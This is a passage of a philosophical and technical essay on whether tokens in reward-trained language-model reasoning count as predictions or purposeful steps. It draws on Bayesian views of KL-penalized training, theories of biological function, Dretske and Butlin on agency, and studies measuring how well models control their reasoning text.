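After outcome training, a model still computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program still draws one. Its reasoning tokens are next-token predictions in that sense, but so are tokens drawn using any rule that assigns probabilities, even one that assigns them at random. To be predictions in a stronger sense, the tokens must predict something that the model can get wrong.

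### The argument from matching

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can be wrong because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. If it rains on only 20% of the days with that forecast, the fault lies in the forecasts. The argument that reward-selected tokens are not predictions starts from this feature:

1. A prediction is answerable to something independent of it.
2. Pretraining supplies this in the form of existing text.
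3. An outcome reward supplies nothing for a reasoning token to match.
4. Outcome training therefore doesn't select reasoning tokens as predictions.

The second premise must be about the model's probabilities rather than each token it generates, because a base model writing a new story also has no next token to match. Anyone can test those probabilities on passages the model hasn't seen. In the toy case from earlier, 10% of the worked solutions in a corpus open with "check". A model that gives the word a probability of 10% has an average loss of 0.325 at the first position, while one that gives it 99% has an average loss of 4.15. In pretraining, that would be a serious error, and further training would correct it. Outcome training can push the probability to 99% and doesn't penalize the higher loss.

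The third premise applies only to tokens before the answer, because a program compares the answer itself with a correct value. A running total of 8599 is also right or wrong as arithmetic, however the model learned to write it. The argument is about the probabilities the model gives to reasoning tokens and doesn't settle whether the sentences they form are true.

### A shopping list and a detective's record

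In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both pieces of paper say "butter", but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word in his record, but the shopper can't correct his by changing the list, because his mistake was in what he bought. Philosophers say the list and the record have different directions of fit, because the purchases are supposed to match the list, while the record is supposed to match the purchases.

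In pretraining, when the model's probabilities don't match the text, training changes the probabilities, not the text.

In outcome training, the reward is more like the shopping list than the reasoning tokens are, since it fixes in advance which answer should come out. The tokens are more like the man's actions in the shop. If an attempt ends with 41 instead of 14, training keeps 14 as the required answer and makes the steps that led to 41 less likely, even though those steps were not an inaccurate copy of anything.

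Some sentences in the reasoning do resemble a list, because later steps are supposed to match them. If a model writes that it will convert a number to decimal and then does something else, the mistake is in the later steps. This follows from what the sentence means, so it is equally true of a plan written by a base model.

### Reward with a penalty as Bayesian inference

The best reply to the argument from matching comes from the KL penalty. With the penalty, training maximizes

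$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $x$ is a whole attempt, $r(x)$ is its reward and $p_0$ is the base model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/p_0(x))$ over the policy's attempts, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

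$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rewrites the objective in terms of $p^*$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimal policy.

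The formula for $p^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model supplying the prior probability of each attempt and the reward acting as evidence that revises it. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then $\beta = 1$ multiplies the probability of a correct attempt relative to a wrong one by about 2.72. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of wrong attempts also approaches zero, while correct attempts keep their relative probabilities. This limit is the base model's distribution conditioned on success, which a program could also produce without training by sampling from the base model and discarding wrong attempts.

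Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they argue that it makes reinforcement learning the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They think the penalized version succeeds because it approximates a target distribution, and that other methods that do so without maximizing reward also work well. They had in mind tasks such as making a model less offensive, where its output should stay varied. Variety matters less when the task is to solve an equation. A 0-or-1 reward also gives every correct attempt the same top score, so it doesn't by itself favour collapse onto a single text.

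The idea applies beyond language models. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a variable to each step of a decision process that records whether the step was optimal. The probability that it was optimal grows exponentially with the reward. One chooses an action by assuming that every step was optimal and inferring which actions probably led to that. This solves a slightly different problem from ordinary reward maximization, because Levine's objective also favours varied choices, and the two coincide only in the limit where that preference disappears. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also describes the framework as a generalization of reinforcement learning, and criticizes the approach.

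### What a successful solution would look like

If penalized training approximates conditioning on success, reasoning tokens predict what a successful solution would look like. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, develop this idea by treating reasoning as a latent variable, which is something unobserved that helps to account for what one observes. Let $x$ be the question and $z$ the reasoning. Then

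$$P(z \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(\text{correct} \mid x, z)}{P(\text{correct} \mid x)}$$

The task resembles filling in missing text between a question and its correct answer. Reasoning is a good candidate for that text if the model would have been fairly likely to write it anyway and it tends to lead to the answer.

In the team's training method, a second model is given a correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that could lead to it. The main model then trains on this reasoning, with more weight on reasoning that is plausible under the main model and from which it can reach the right answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 55.7% on five maths benchmarks after this training, compared with 48.2% when the second model wrote without the hint.

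This fits a popular view of language models as simulators of text. A base model has no fixed character of its own and can continue a physicist's lecture or a confused student's homework, depending on the text it is given. Conditioning on success would then make the model simulate a solver who gets the answer right instead of a typical solver. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes a similar view, drawing on Korbak's result to describe penalized training as an approximate update of a pretrained model on the reward.

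If the reply is correct, the third premise of the argument from matching is false. Reasoning tokens would have the successful attempts in the base model's distribution to match, which don't change when training changes the policy.

### Conditioning the "check" case

In the toy case, the base model opens 10% of its attempts with "check". It succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 40% of the others, so "check" opens 18% of the successful ones (0.08/0.44). A model that imitates the successful attempts and gives "check" a probability of 18% is still predicting text in the ordinary sense, although the text now comes from the base model's own attempts.

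Maximizing reward instead raises the share of responses that open with "check" to 100%, as shown earlier. That calculation assumed that training could change how often the model opens with "check" but not how well it solves a problem after either opening.

Repeated conditioning connects the two results. With the answering step fixed, success is always twice as likely after "check", so each round of conditioning doubles the odds. These start at 1 to 9, and after $n$ rounds they are $2^n$ to 9:

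| Policy | Share opening with "check" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 44% |
| Conditioned once, answering step also conditioned | 18% | 100% |
| Conditioned once, answering step fixed | 18% | 47% |
| Conditioned five times, answering step fixed | 78% | 71% |
| Conditioned ten times, answering step fixed | 99% | 80% |
| Reward maximized, answering step fixed | 100% | 80% |

When conditioning covers the whole attempt, including the answering step, every attempt succeeds after one round. Conditioning again changes nothing, so "check" stays at 18%. The formula for $p^*$ describes this case, but a real network may not be able to match it. If the base model sometimes guesses the last step, conditioning on success keeps the guesses that happened to be correct, and there may be no way to adjust the network so that it always guesses correctly.

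Levine discusses a closely related problem in environments where chance affects the outcome. Conditioning on success there also means inferring that chance was favourable, so the resulting agent takes excessive risks, as if it could influence its luck. Levine's solution is to hold the behaviour of the environment fixed and infer only the agent's choices. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, but the network's limited ability to answer from that text plays a similar role.

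A penalty can keep the share down even when the answering step is fixed. The best odds of opening with "check" are then

$$\frac{1}{9}\,e^{0.4/\beta}$$

because the word raises the expected reward by 0.4. This gives a share of 14% when $\beta$ is 1, 86% when it is 0.1, and practically 100% when it is 0.01. To keep the share at 18% or less, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.58.

### A target that moves

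Gradient training on a 0-or-1 reward resembles repeatedly conditioning the model on success. Zhou and colleagues show that each update moves the probabilities of the reasoning towards the current model's distribution conditioned on success, with a strength proportional to the current success rate. In the "check" case, conditioning on success raises the probability from 10% to 18.2%. Multiplying the difference, 0.082, by the success rate, 0.44, gives 0.036, which is the push from reward calculated earlier for a model at 10%. GRPO keeps the direction but changes the strength to $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the success rate on the question, so it learns faster from easy questions than from hard ones.

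Once the model opens 18% of its attempts with "check", however, 31% of its successful attempts open that way, and when the model reaches 31%, the share among its successes is 47%. Each step has a target that the model could miss, but the target consists of the model's own successes and changes as the model does. This repairs the argument from matching. After one round of conditioning, the tokens can be checked against a fixed set of texts that the policy can't influence. After ten rounds with a fixed answering step, the model opens with "check" 99% of the time, and only texts written by some version of the trained model would match that rate.

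A policy's tokens are not predictions just because the policy can be written as a Bayesian posterior. The 99% is the conditional probability that an opening was "check", given that ten independent attempts with the same opening all succeeded. But any policy can be described in a similar way by defining the reward as $\beta\log(\pi(x)/p_0(x))$, provided the base model gives some probability to every text the policy can produce. For example, a model that answers every question with "marinade" is the base model updated on a reward for saying "marinade".

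The inference account treats training as conditioning on success, which leaves a word's probability unchanged if success is equally likely with and without it. But in real training, shared credit can make such a word more common by accident, even though it is neither a good prediction of successful text nor a useful step towards an answer. The rise of "overshadow" in o3's reasoning amounts to as many as 16 doublings. Exact conditioning could produce this only if the word were repeatedly associated with success, and there is no evidence that it was.

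### How strong the penalty is in practice

Developers sometimes condition on success roughly once. For R1, DeepSeek sampled attempts from an intermediate model, kept the correct ones and trained on them. Zhou and colleagues show that such filtering can at best produce the sampled model's distribution conditioned on success, as in the 18% case. But the intermediate model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the filtering added one more round of conditioning to many earlier ones.

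R1-Zero is much closer to the repeated case. In the toy calculation, a penalty as weak as R1-Zero's would hardly restrain "check". DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference model, which divided the run into 26 periods, each using the previous period's result as its prior. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the penalty's coefficient isn't directly comparable with the $\beta$ above, but the replacements would let changes accumulate even under a stronger penalty.

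Some recipes omit the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system that rewards only correct answers, leaves it out because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model for reasoning about images did best with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, averaging 73.7% on a test of spatial understanding, and did noticeably worse without a penalty. In *APO* (2025), which also deals with models that read images, removing the penalty improved reasoning at most stages of training but lowered scores on general benchmarks.

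A weak penalty for diverging from the base model can still hold some tokens close to it. With a coefficient of 0.01, the odds of a habit that raises the success rate by 40 percentage points can grow by a factor of $e^{40}$, enough for it to take over. The odds of a word that raises the success rate by 0.1 points grow by only about 11%. Within one reasoning text, the choice between "so" and "thus" may therefore still follow human usage, while the decision to recheck a result depends mostly on reward.

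The length of training also matters because stopping early, like a penalty, keeps the policy near its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. A short run without a penalty may resemble one or two rounds of conditioning, and a long run with a weak penalty may resemble ten.

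Bayesian updating also can't raise a probability from zero. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) criticizes the usual penalty for confining training to texts the reference model could have written, and proposes a different penalty to encourage exploration. Since a language model gives every text some probability, this restriction is in practice the limit on sampling discussed earlier.

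### Rewarding a thought for improving a prediction

Some training methods reward reasoning explicitly for helping the model predict text. In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at NVIDIA and other institutions have a model write a short thought before it predicts the next token of an existing document. The reward for a thought $c$ is

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

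where $x_t$ is the token that really comes next and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the document continues with "1776" and the thought raises the probability of that token from 20% to 80%, the reward is 1.39. If the thought lowers it to 10%, the reward is −0.69.

Hatamizadeh's team applied this to one randomly chosen position per document. The average score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. The advantage shrank but remained after both versions went through the same further training.

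The argument from matching applies here only to the token after the thought, because the document contains nothing for the thought itself to match. Two different thoughts that raise the probability of "1776" to 80% earn the same reward, and the update changes only the probabilities of the thought's tokens. The thought's tokens contribute to a prediction as a forecaster's calculations contribute to a forecast.

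In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) make the prediction depend even more on the reasoning. Their model writes its reasoning, then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone, without the question. The reward is the log-probability it gives the correct answer, compared with the log-probability an untrained copy gives that answer from its own reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. A version that kept the question in the input reached 63.3%.

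In this method, training also improves the answering step directly, and a KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to the original model's language. The reasoning that Llama wrote for GSM8K problems also helped other models predict the answers, including the much older and weaker GPT-2, so the text was evidently informative in ordinary language. Still, its reward depended on what a model could predict after reading it, and no reference text specified what it should contain.

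Both methods resemble ordinary outcome training. A reward for a correct final answer also compares the end of the text with an independent reference and gives the reasoning no target to match. RLP replaces the answer with the next word of a document and gives partial credit. If the argument from matching holds for R1-Zero's reasoning, it also holds for the thoughts these methods produce.

### Predictions that make themselves true

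The argument's first premise, that something independent of a prediction must determine whether it is true, may be too strict. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the philosopher J. David Velleman argued that an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. Someone who decides to leave at six believes they will, and the belief helps make it happen. It is still a belief about the future, and it can be false if the person falls asleep.

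A model's probabilities seem to fit this description only in part. The model's forecast comes true because the model made it, but unlike Velleman's belief, it can't fail. If the model gives "check" a probability of 78%, the program writes "check" in 78% of attempts. If the model had given it 5%, the program would have written it in 5% of attempts, and the forecast would have been just as accurate.

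Lowering the sampling temperature makes the program's choices differ from the model's probabilities. If a model gives "check" a probability of 78% and the only alternative 22%, the program will write "check" about 86% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. If the 78% were a forecast of what the program will write, it would be about 8 percentage points too low. Developers would not treat this as an error in the model, and outcome training would not correct it.

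Whole sentences fit Velleman's idea better. When a model writes "I'll check this by substituting 14 back into the equation", it becomes more likely to do the substitution, because it continues from what it has written, but it may still do something else. The sentence can therefore be a self-fulfilling prediction that sometimes fails. The first premise should require only that a prediction can turn out wrong. Some sentences in reward-trained reasoning meet that condition, even if the probabilities behind their individual tokens do not.

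### Taking one's own output as evidence

A model that predicts what a successful writer would write next can go wrong when it treats its own words as that writer's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns to predict the expert's games without being told where the prize is.

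The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though it has a 50% chance of finding a frog.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location, but the model's own choice is not. They propose treating the model's actions as interventions, a term from causal inference for values set from outside the system. The model's choice should then change its predictions about the effects of that choice but not about its causes, so the expected chance of a prize stays at 50%.

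They add that conditioning on a goal can cause the same delusion, which is a problem for the idea that a model should predict successful solutions. Every game in the expert's record ends with a prize, so instructing the model to play as in a winning game gives it no information about which box to open. It picks one at random and predicts that it will win. Similarly, a base model prompted for an expert's solution may write "clearly, the total is 8699" without having worked out the total, then continue as if it had.

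The delusion doesn't arise if the model has all the information the expert had. A maths question contains everything that determines its answer, but a network that can't do the calculation in one pass can still write a total without having reliably computed it. That puts it in much the same position as a player who can't see inside the boxes.

Outcome training can teach a model to recheck its work about as often as its own error rate warrants, because it scores the model's own attempts. Suppose 2% of the totals in published solutions are wrong, but 30% of the model's are. A model that predicts published text will rarely recheck a total, since the people who wrote it rarely needed to. Under an outcome reward, attempts that recheck will succeed more often, so training will make rechecking more common than it is in print. The model's reasoning then predicts what an expert would write less accurately,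 but it is more likely to reach the right answer.

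## Whether reward-selected tokens are steps taken for a purpose

When outcome training teaches a model to recheck its totals, calling a recheck instrumental can mean that it helps the model reach the answer, that the model has the habit because earlier rechecks led to rewards, or that the model rechecks in order to get the answer right. Philosophers distinguish these as causal role, selected function and intention, and a token can have one without the others.

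### What a token contributes now

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins explained a part's function as its contribution to something a system can do, regardless of the part's history. To identify functions, one picks an ability of the system and works out how the parts produce it together. For example, the heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps the circulatory system carry oxygen and food around the body.

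A causal-role function depends on which capacity one picks. The heart's sound contributes nothing to circulation, but it contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose a patient with a stethoscope. Similarly, a remark about how neat a problem is may not help the model reach the answer but can still make the response sound friendlier. If the capacity is reaching the answer, a reasoning token has a causal role when the answer depends on it.

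An outcome reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning tokens to affect the answer. Writing out steps improved PaLM's accuracy without any such training. Yu and colleagues found that, on many of their 40 tasks, a small model's answer was in effect fixed before it began reasoning, even after outcome training.

### Why a habit is there

Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) brought history into the definition of function. For Wright, a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts exist because they pump, not because they make a sound, so pumping is their function. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a gas leak that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose. Wright's definition implausibly makes poisoning people the leak's function.

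In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan proposes that, roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things and what those things did helps explain why the copies exist. The leak does not meet this condition because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. Her account also explains how a thing can have a function it never performs. For example, most sperm never fertilize an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function.

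Outcome training changes the model's parameters, so it preserves a tendency to write certain tokens in certain situations, not the tokens themselves. Butlin draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to argue that learning from feedback can give such tendencies functions, much as natural selection gives hearts theirs, since the tendencies persist because of their effects. A habit of rechecking can therefore have the function of correcting errors, and a particular "wait" can be part of that habit even when there is no error to correct.

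However, persisting under a reward is not enough to give a token a selected function. *The Nature of Selection* (Elliott Sober, 1984) describes a toy that sorts balls through a series of sieves. Only green balls reach the bottom, because the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects them for their size, not their color. GRPO can have the same result because the tokens in an attempt share credit. The remark about the neat problem may spread because it appeared in correct attempts, but it has no selected function if it did nothing to make them correct.

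### What an intention would require

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that people act for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action. For example, someone opens a window to cool a room if she wants the room cooler, believes opening the window will cool it, and opens it because of that desire and belief.

A model writes "wait" in order to reach the right answer only if something in it represents the right answer as a goal and rechecking as a way to get there, and those representations make "wait" more probable. They need not be conscious or much like human desires, but an outcome reward doesn't require them. In the toy case from earlier, training raises one number, the probability of opening with "check". A policy that merely stored a high value for that number would earn as much reward as one that represented why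 checking helps.

### Four hard cases

When Kojima and colleagues prompted PaLM to think step by step, its accuracy rose, so at least some of the steps must have had a causal role. The model wrote steps because pretraining had favoured text like what people write, not because a reward for correct answers had selected the habit. Pretraining favours the wording of a solution equally whether or not the steps helped the person who wrote them. This counts against the view that the model's steps inherit a function from people, who write out their working because it helps.

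A vestigial token is the reverse case, because training has reinforced it even though it does not help. If it spread only through shared credit, then like the green balls it never had a function. Some of the loan analyses may have helped early in training. If so, they either lost their function or still have it but no longer perform it. Philosophers disagree about which is right, because some count only a trait's recent history when deciding its function. A model could in principle write a useless token intending it to help, just as a person can take a useless remedy believing it works.

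The third case is a distilled model that learned to write "wait" by imitating R1. The word may well have a causal role in such a model, since Bogdan and colleagues found influential sentences in a distilled model. Its selected function is less clear, because the model only learned to match examples. However, reward had shaped the habits in those examples, and on Millikan's account a copy can inherit its original's function, so the distilled "wait" can have the function of correcting errors.

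The last case is a useful token that no model has written before in that context. Suppose a model adds five numbers that nobody has ever added together and writes a correct running total. No earlier copy of that total could have earned a reward in the same calculation. Millikan discusses a similar problem, in which a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern still has the function of matching the background, because the skin's mechanism is for producing matching patterns. In the same way, a new total can get its function from the habit of keeping totals.

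If a model rechecked its work for the first time because the program happened to draw an unlikely token, the recheck might correct the answer, but it would have no selected function, just as a useful mutation has none when it first occurs.

| Token | Causal role | Selected function | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model's worked step | Yes, if it improves the answer | Matching human text | Perhaps only as part of imitating a writer |
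| A vestigial remark | None | None, or one that it no longer performs | Possible, if the model treats it as useful |
| A distilled model's "wait" | Yes, if it changes the answer | Error correction, if copying passes functions on | Possible, but imitation is enough to explain it |
| A new running total | Yes, if later steps use it | Derived from the habit of keeping totals | Possible, but the habit is enough to explain it |

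### Dretske on acting because of what a state indicates

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how learning might lead from a mere habit to behaviour governed by thought. Butlin sets out three conditions for a piece of behaviour to count as an action:

1. Some type of internal state is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
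3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets while exploring and finds them tasty. Its visual system already enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet, and learning connects that state to pecking. Seeing a pellet triggers each peck, but the state came to cause pecking because it had occurred when red pellets were present. According to Dretske, the state has come to represent red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

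The same could be true of "wait". An internal state might tend to occur after the model writes a wrong total, and outcome training might strengthen the link from that state to "wait" because rechecking then corrected errors. The model would then write "wait" because the state indicates a mistake. To establish this, researchers would need to find a state that tracks errors and follow its link to "wait" during training. They could start with the internal features that influence "wait" in one distilled model, but a feature can raise the probability of a word without tracking errors.

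Dretske requires learning because otherwise a thermostat would act when it turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would also act, since some state inside it must track the season. Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak even with this requirement. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when its internal activity matched a pattern correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions, but Butlin does not think it pursues any goal.

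A base model also meets Dretske's conditions. If one of its internal states correlates with mistakes in human text, pretraining can link that state to "wait" because people write the word after mistakes. Dretske's conditions therefore identify behaviour that depends on what a state indicates, but they don't distinguish outcome training from next-token prediction.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning and agency

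Butlin argues that the difference lies in how a system learns. AlexNet received the correct label after each picture, and its output had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner receives a reward that does not specify the correct output, and its outputs affect the situations it faces next. To do well, it has to learn some actions that bring little reward themselves but lead to opportunities for more, like the thought actions in Hanna and Corrado's analysis.

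Butlin therefore calls a system an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the learning, and the learning serves to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes.

The learner doesn't have to represent where its actions lead. One of Butlin's examples, Monte Carlo control, averages the total reward received after each action and favours actions with higher averages. It keeps no record of the situations each action leads to, but those situations affect the totals and so influence what it learns. Of his examples, this is the closest to GRPO, which also learns from the outcomes of whole attempts.

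Butlin does not consider language models with only pretraining to be agents. A program may feed their output back to them when people use them, but none did so during training. He argues that a model can't write one word for the sake of later ones unless its outputs affected its inputs in training and it has some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. R1-Zero's training met both requirements, because the model read each of its tokens before writing the next and a program scored the finished attempt. R1-Zero therefore seems to qualify as an agent by his standard.

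His treatment of slot machines raises a difficulty for this conclusion. He denies agency to systems that only learn which of several machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation for the next play. GRPO looks much like this if one treats the whole response as a single action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

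When every token gets the same advantage, the basic policy-gradient update is the same whether the response counts as one action or thousands, so the update formula can't settle whether R1-Zero is an agent. The better reason for counting the tokens separately is that the program runs the model again after each one, and a reasoning token can affect the reward only through the tokens that follow it.

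Butlin also considers a system that learns by imitation to behave exactly like a reward-trained agent. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to the instrumental value of the original's actions, even though that value helps explain the training examples. A distilled model is close to this case. On Butlin's view, it and its teacher could write the same "wait" in the same place, but only the teacher would be acting. He similarly accepts that a perfect replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent because it has no history of learning.

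This distinction is harder to apply when developers sample a model's attempts, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Each update is ordinary imitation, but the tokens it favours depend on which of the model's own attempts succeeded. It seems reasonable to judge the whole cycle rather than each update, and the cycle is sensitive to instrumental value. But if developers trained a copy of the starting model on the same examples in the same order, it would end up with the same parameters. Butlin's account seems to imply that the original learned to act while the copy learned only to imitate. Anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept.

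### Whether selection gives a policy goals

A critic could accept Butlin's description of the training and still deny that the trained policy has goals. Past rewards explain why the policy gives "wait" a certain probability, but that doesn't imply that anything in the policy represents correct answers as a goal. Similarly, evolution favoured a taste for sugar because energy-rich food helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people don't eat sugar in order to have children.

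The toy case has the same gap. Once the model can solve the problems equally well without "check", the reward no longer changes how often the model writes it, and the rate stays at 70%. A person who wrote "check" only to solve the problem would have no reason to continue once they knew it no longer helped.

Psychologists have tested for this difference in rats. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. The rats pressed less in a later test, during which the lever delivered no pellets. Their pressing depended on how much they currently wanted the food. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the pellets became unappealing. Reward had established the behaviour in both experiments, but long training had made it a habit that no longer depended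 on the value of the food.

In Butlin's account, a goal sets a standard for judging a system's outputs, and the standard comes from the system's history. He notes that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed instead of habitual. R1-Zero can therefore have the goal of answering correctly in Butlin's sense even if all its reasoning is habit. The critic's objection doesn't refute Butlin, but it does show that we can't infer intention directly from outcome training.

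A model's ability to predict text may be part of what it needs to form an intention. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A language model can already predict what tends to follow "wait" and what tends to follow "so the answer is". Butlin considers such prediction a crucial step along one route to agency, if the system can also evaluate the predicted results and use them to choose. Outcome training would favour a network that learned to do this internally, but it would equally favour one that learned when writing "wait" tends to be rewarded, without predicting what would follow, as long as both wrote the same text.

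### Thoughts that simply come

Requiring an intention behind every token may set a standard that people don't meet either. In "Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity" (2003), Galen Strawson argued that most thinking happens to us. We can turn our minds to a problem and bring them back when they wander, but then we have to wait for something to occur to us. If someone asks an adult for 7 × 8, 56 usually just comes to mind.

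If Strawson is right, the best place to look for intentions is in the steps that direct the rest. In Bogdan and colleagues' problem about binary digits, the model wrote a sentence suggesting a way to reach the answer, which was to convert the number to decimal, and then did so. The sentence's meaning affected the later steps, because sentences with other meanings led to different results. In a fairly clear sense, the model did the conversion in order to count the digits, though the suggestion itself may have come as spontaneously as 56 does.

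The comparison is limited because Strawson was writing about thoughts, whereas reasoning tokens are also written output. A person who thinks of a word while working on paper can decide not to write it down. If a model writes its reasoning on purpose, one might expect it to have some similar control over what it writes.

### How well models control their reasoning text

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reports that the current frontier models in that group followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

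The models controlled their final answers much better than their reasoning, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The article's top score for reasoning, 36.1%, is above OpenAI's range for current models, but that range probably leaves out the older model that earned the score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models often wrote that they were failing. GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

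Larger open models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. OpenAI also tracked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model during reinforcement learning on maths, and the model's score fell by more than a factor of ten.

Part of the difficulty comes from the first word of the reasoning. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" 99.89% of the time. Instructions to write in capitals, in Spanish or in some other unusual way lowered this only to 99.40%. The instructions made suitable openings more likely, but the total probability of those openings stayed below 0.25%.

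When Van Deventer and colleagues blocked "Okay" and "Alright" at the start, Qwen3-32B's average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4%, and to 49.0% when the prompt also included an example of compliant reasoning. Much of the apparent lack of control therefore came from a fixed opening that the model could work without. Outcome training does little to remove such openings, as the unnecessary "Okay" in the earlier example of four attempts showed.

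Control also involves more than one ability. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding markers to their reasoning also tended to be good at changing its style, with an average correlation of 0.61 among these tasks. But the ability to leave things out had an average correlation of −0.29 with the other tasks.

Six months after OpenAI's study, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the test. When reasoning for 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own evaluation, with much lower control over longer reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example where three models had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while reasoning about a physics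 question. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the rule but still broke it. Sol tried to avoid the problem by writing mostly symbols. Astra followed the rule from its first word. All three answered the question correctly.

### Why reward training can lower control or raise it

The effect of training on control may depend on what the training rewards. That would reconcile the tenfold fall in the OLMo model with the November 2026 finding by Pachocki and colleagues that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise control.

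Reinforcement learning on maths problems rewards correct answers, and the problems presumably contain no instructions about how to reason, so the model practises its usual way of writing many thousands of times and never has to change it. A broader run may include tasks that reward following instructions, and the model may then apply that skill to its reasoning. Training text written by other models could also contain examples of controlled reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to increase control over reasoning.

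Reward may not be the main cause of the fall either. Fu, Li and colleagues found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that models often become worse at following instructions after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and also after distillation on long reasoning. Length itself makes a strict instruction harder to obey. If a model has a 98% chance of following a rule in each sentence, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of following the rule in all of ten sentences but only a 13% chance in all of 100. Training that lengthens the reasoning can therefore lower the score without changing the model's control over each sentence.

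Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1% with reasoning of similar length, so length can't fully explain Astra's lead. Astra may have more control partly because it depends less on what it writes, since a model that can find the answer in a single pass can fill its reasoning with anything. The AI Security Institute estimated that without written reasoning Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

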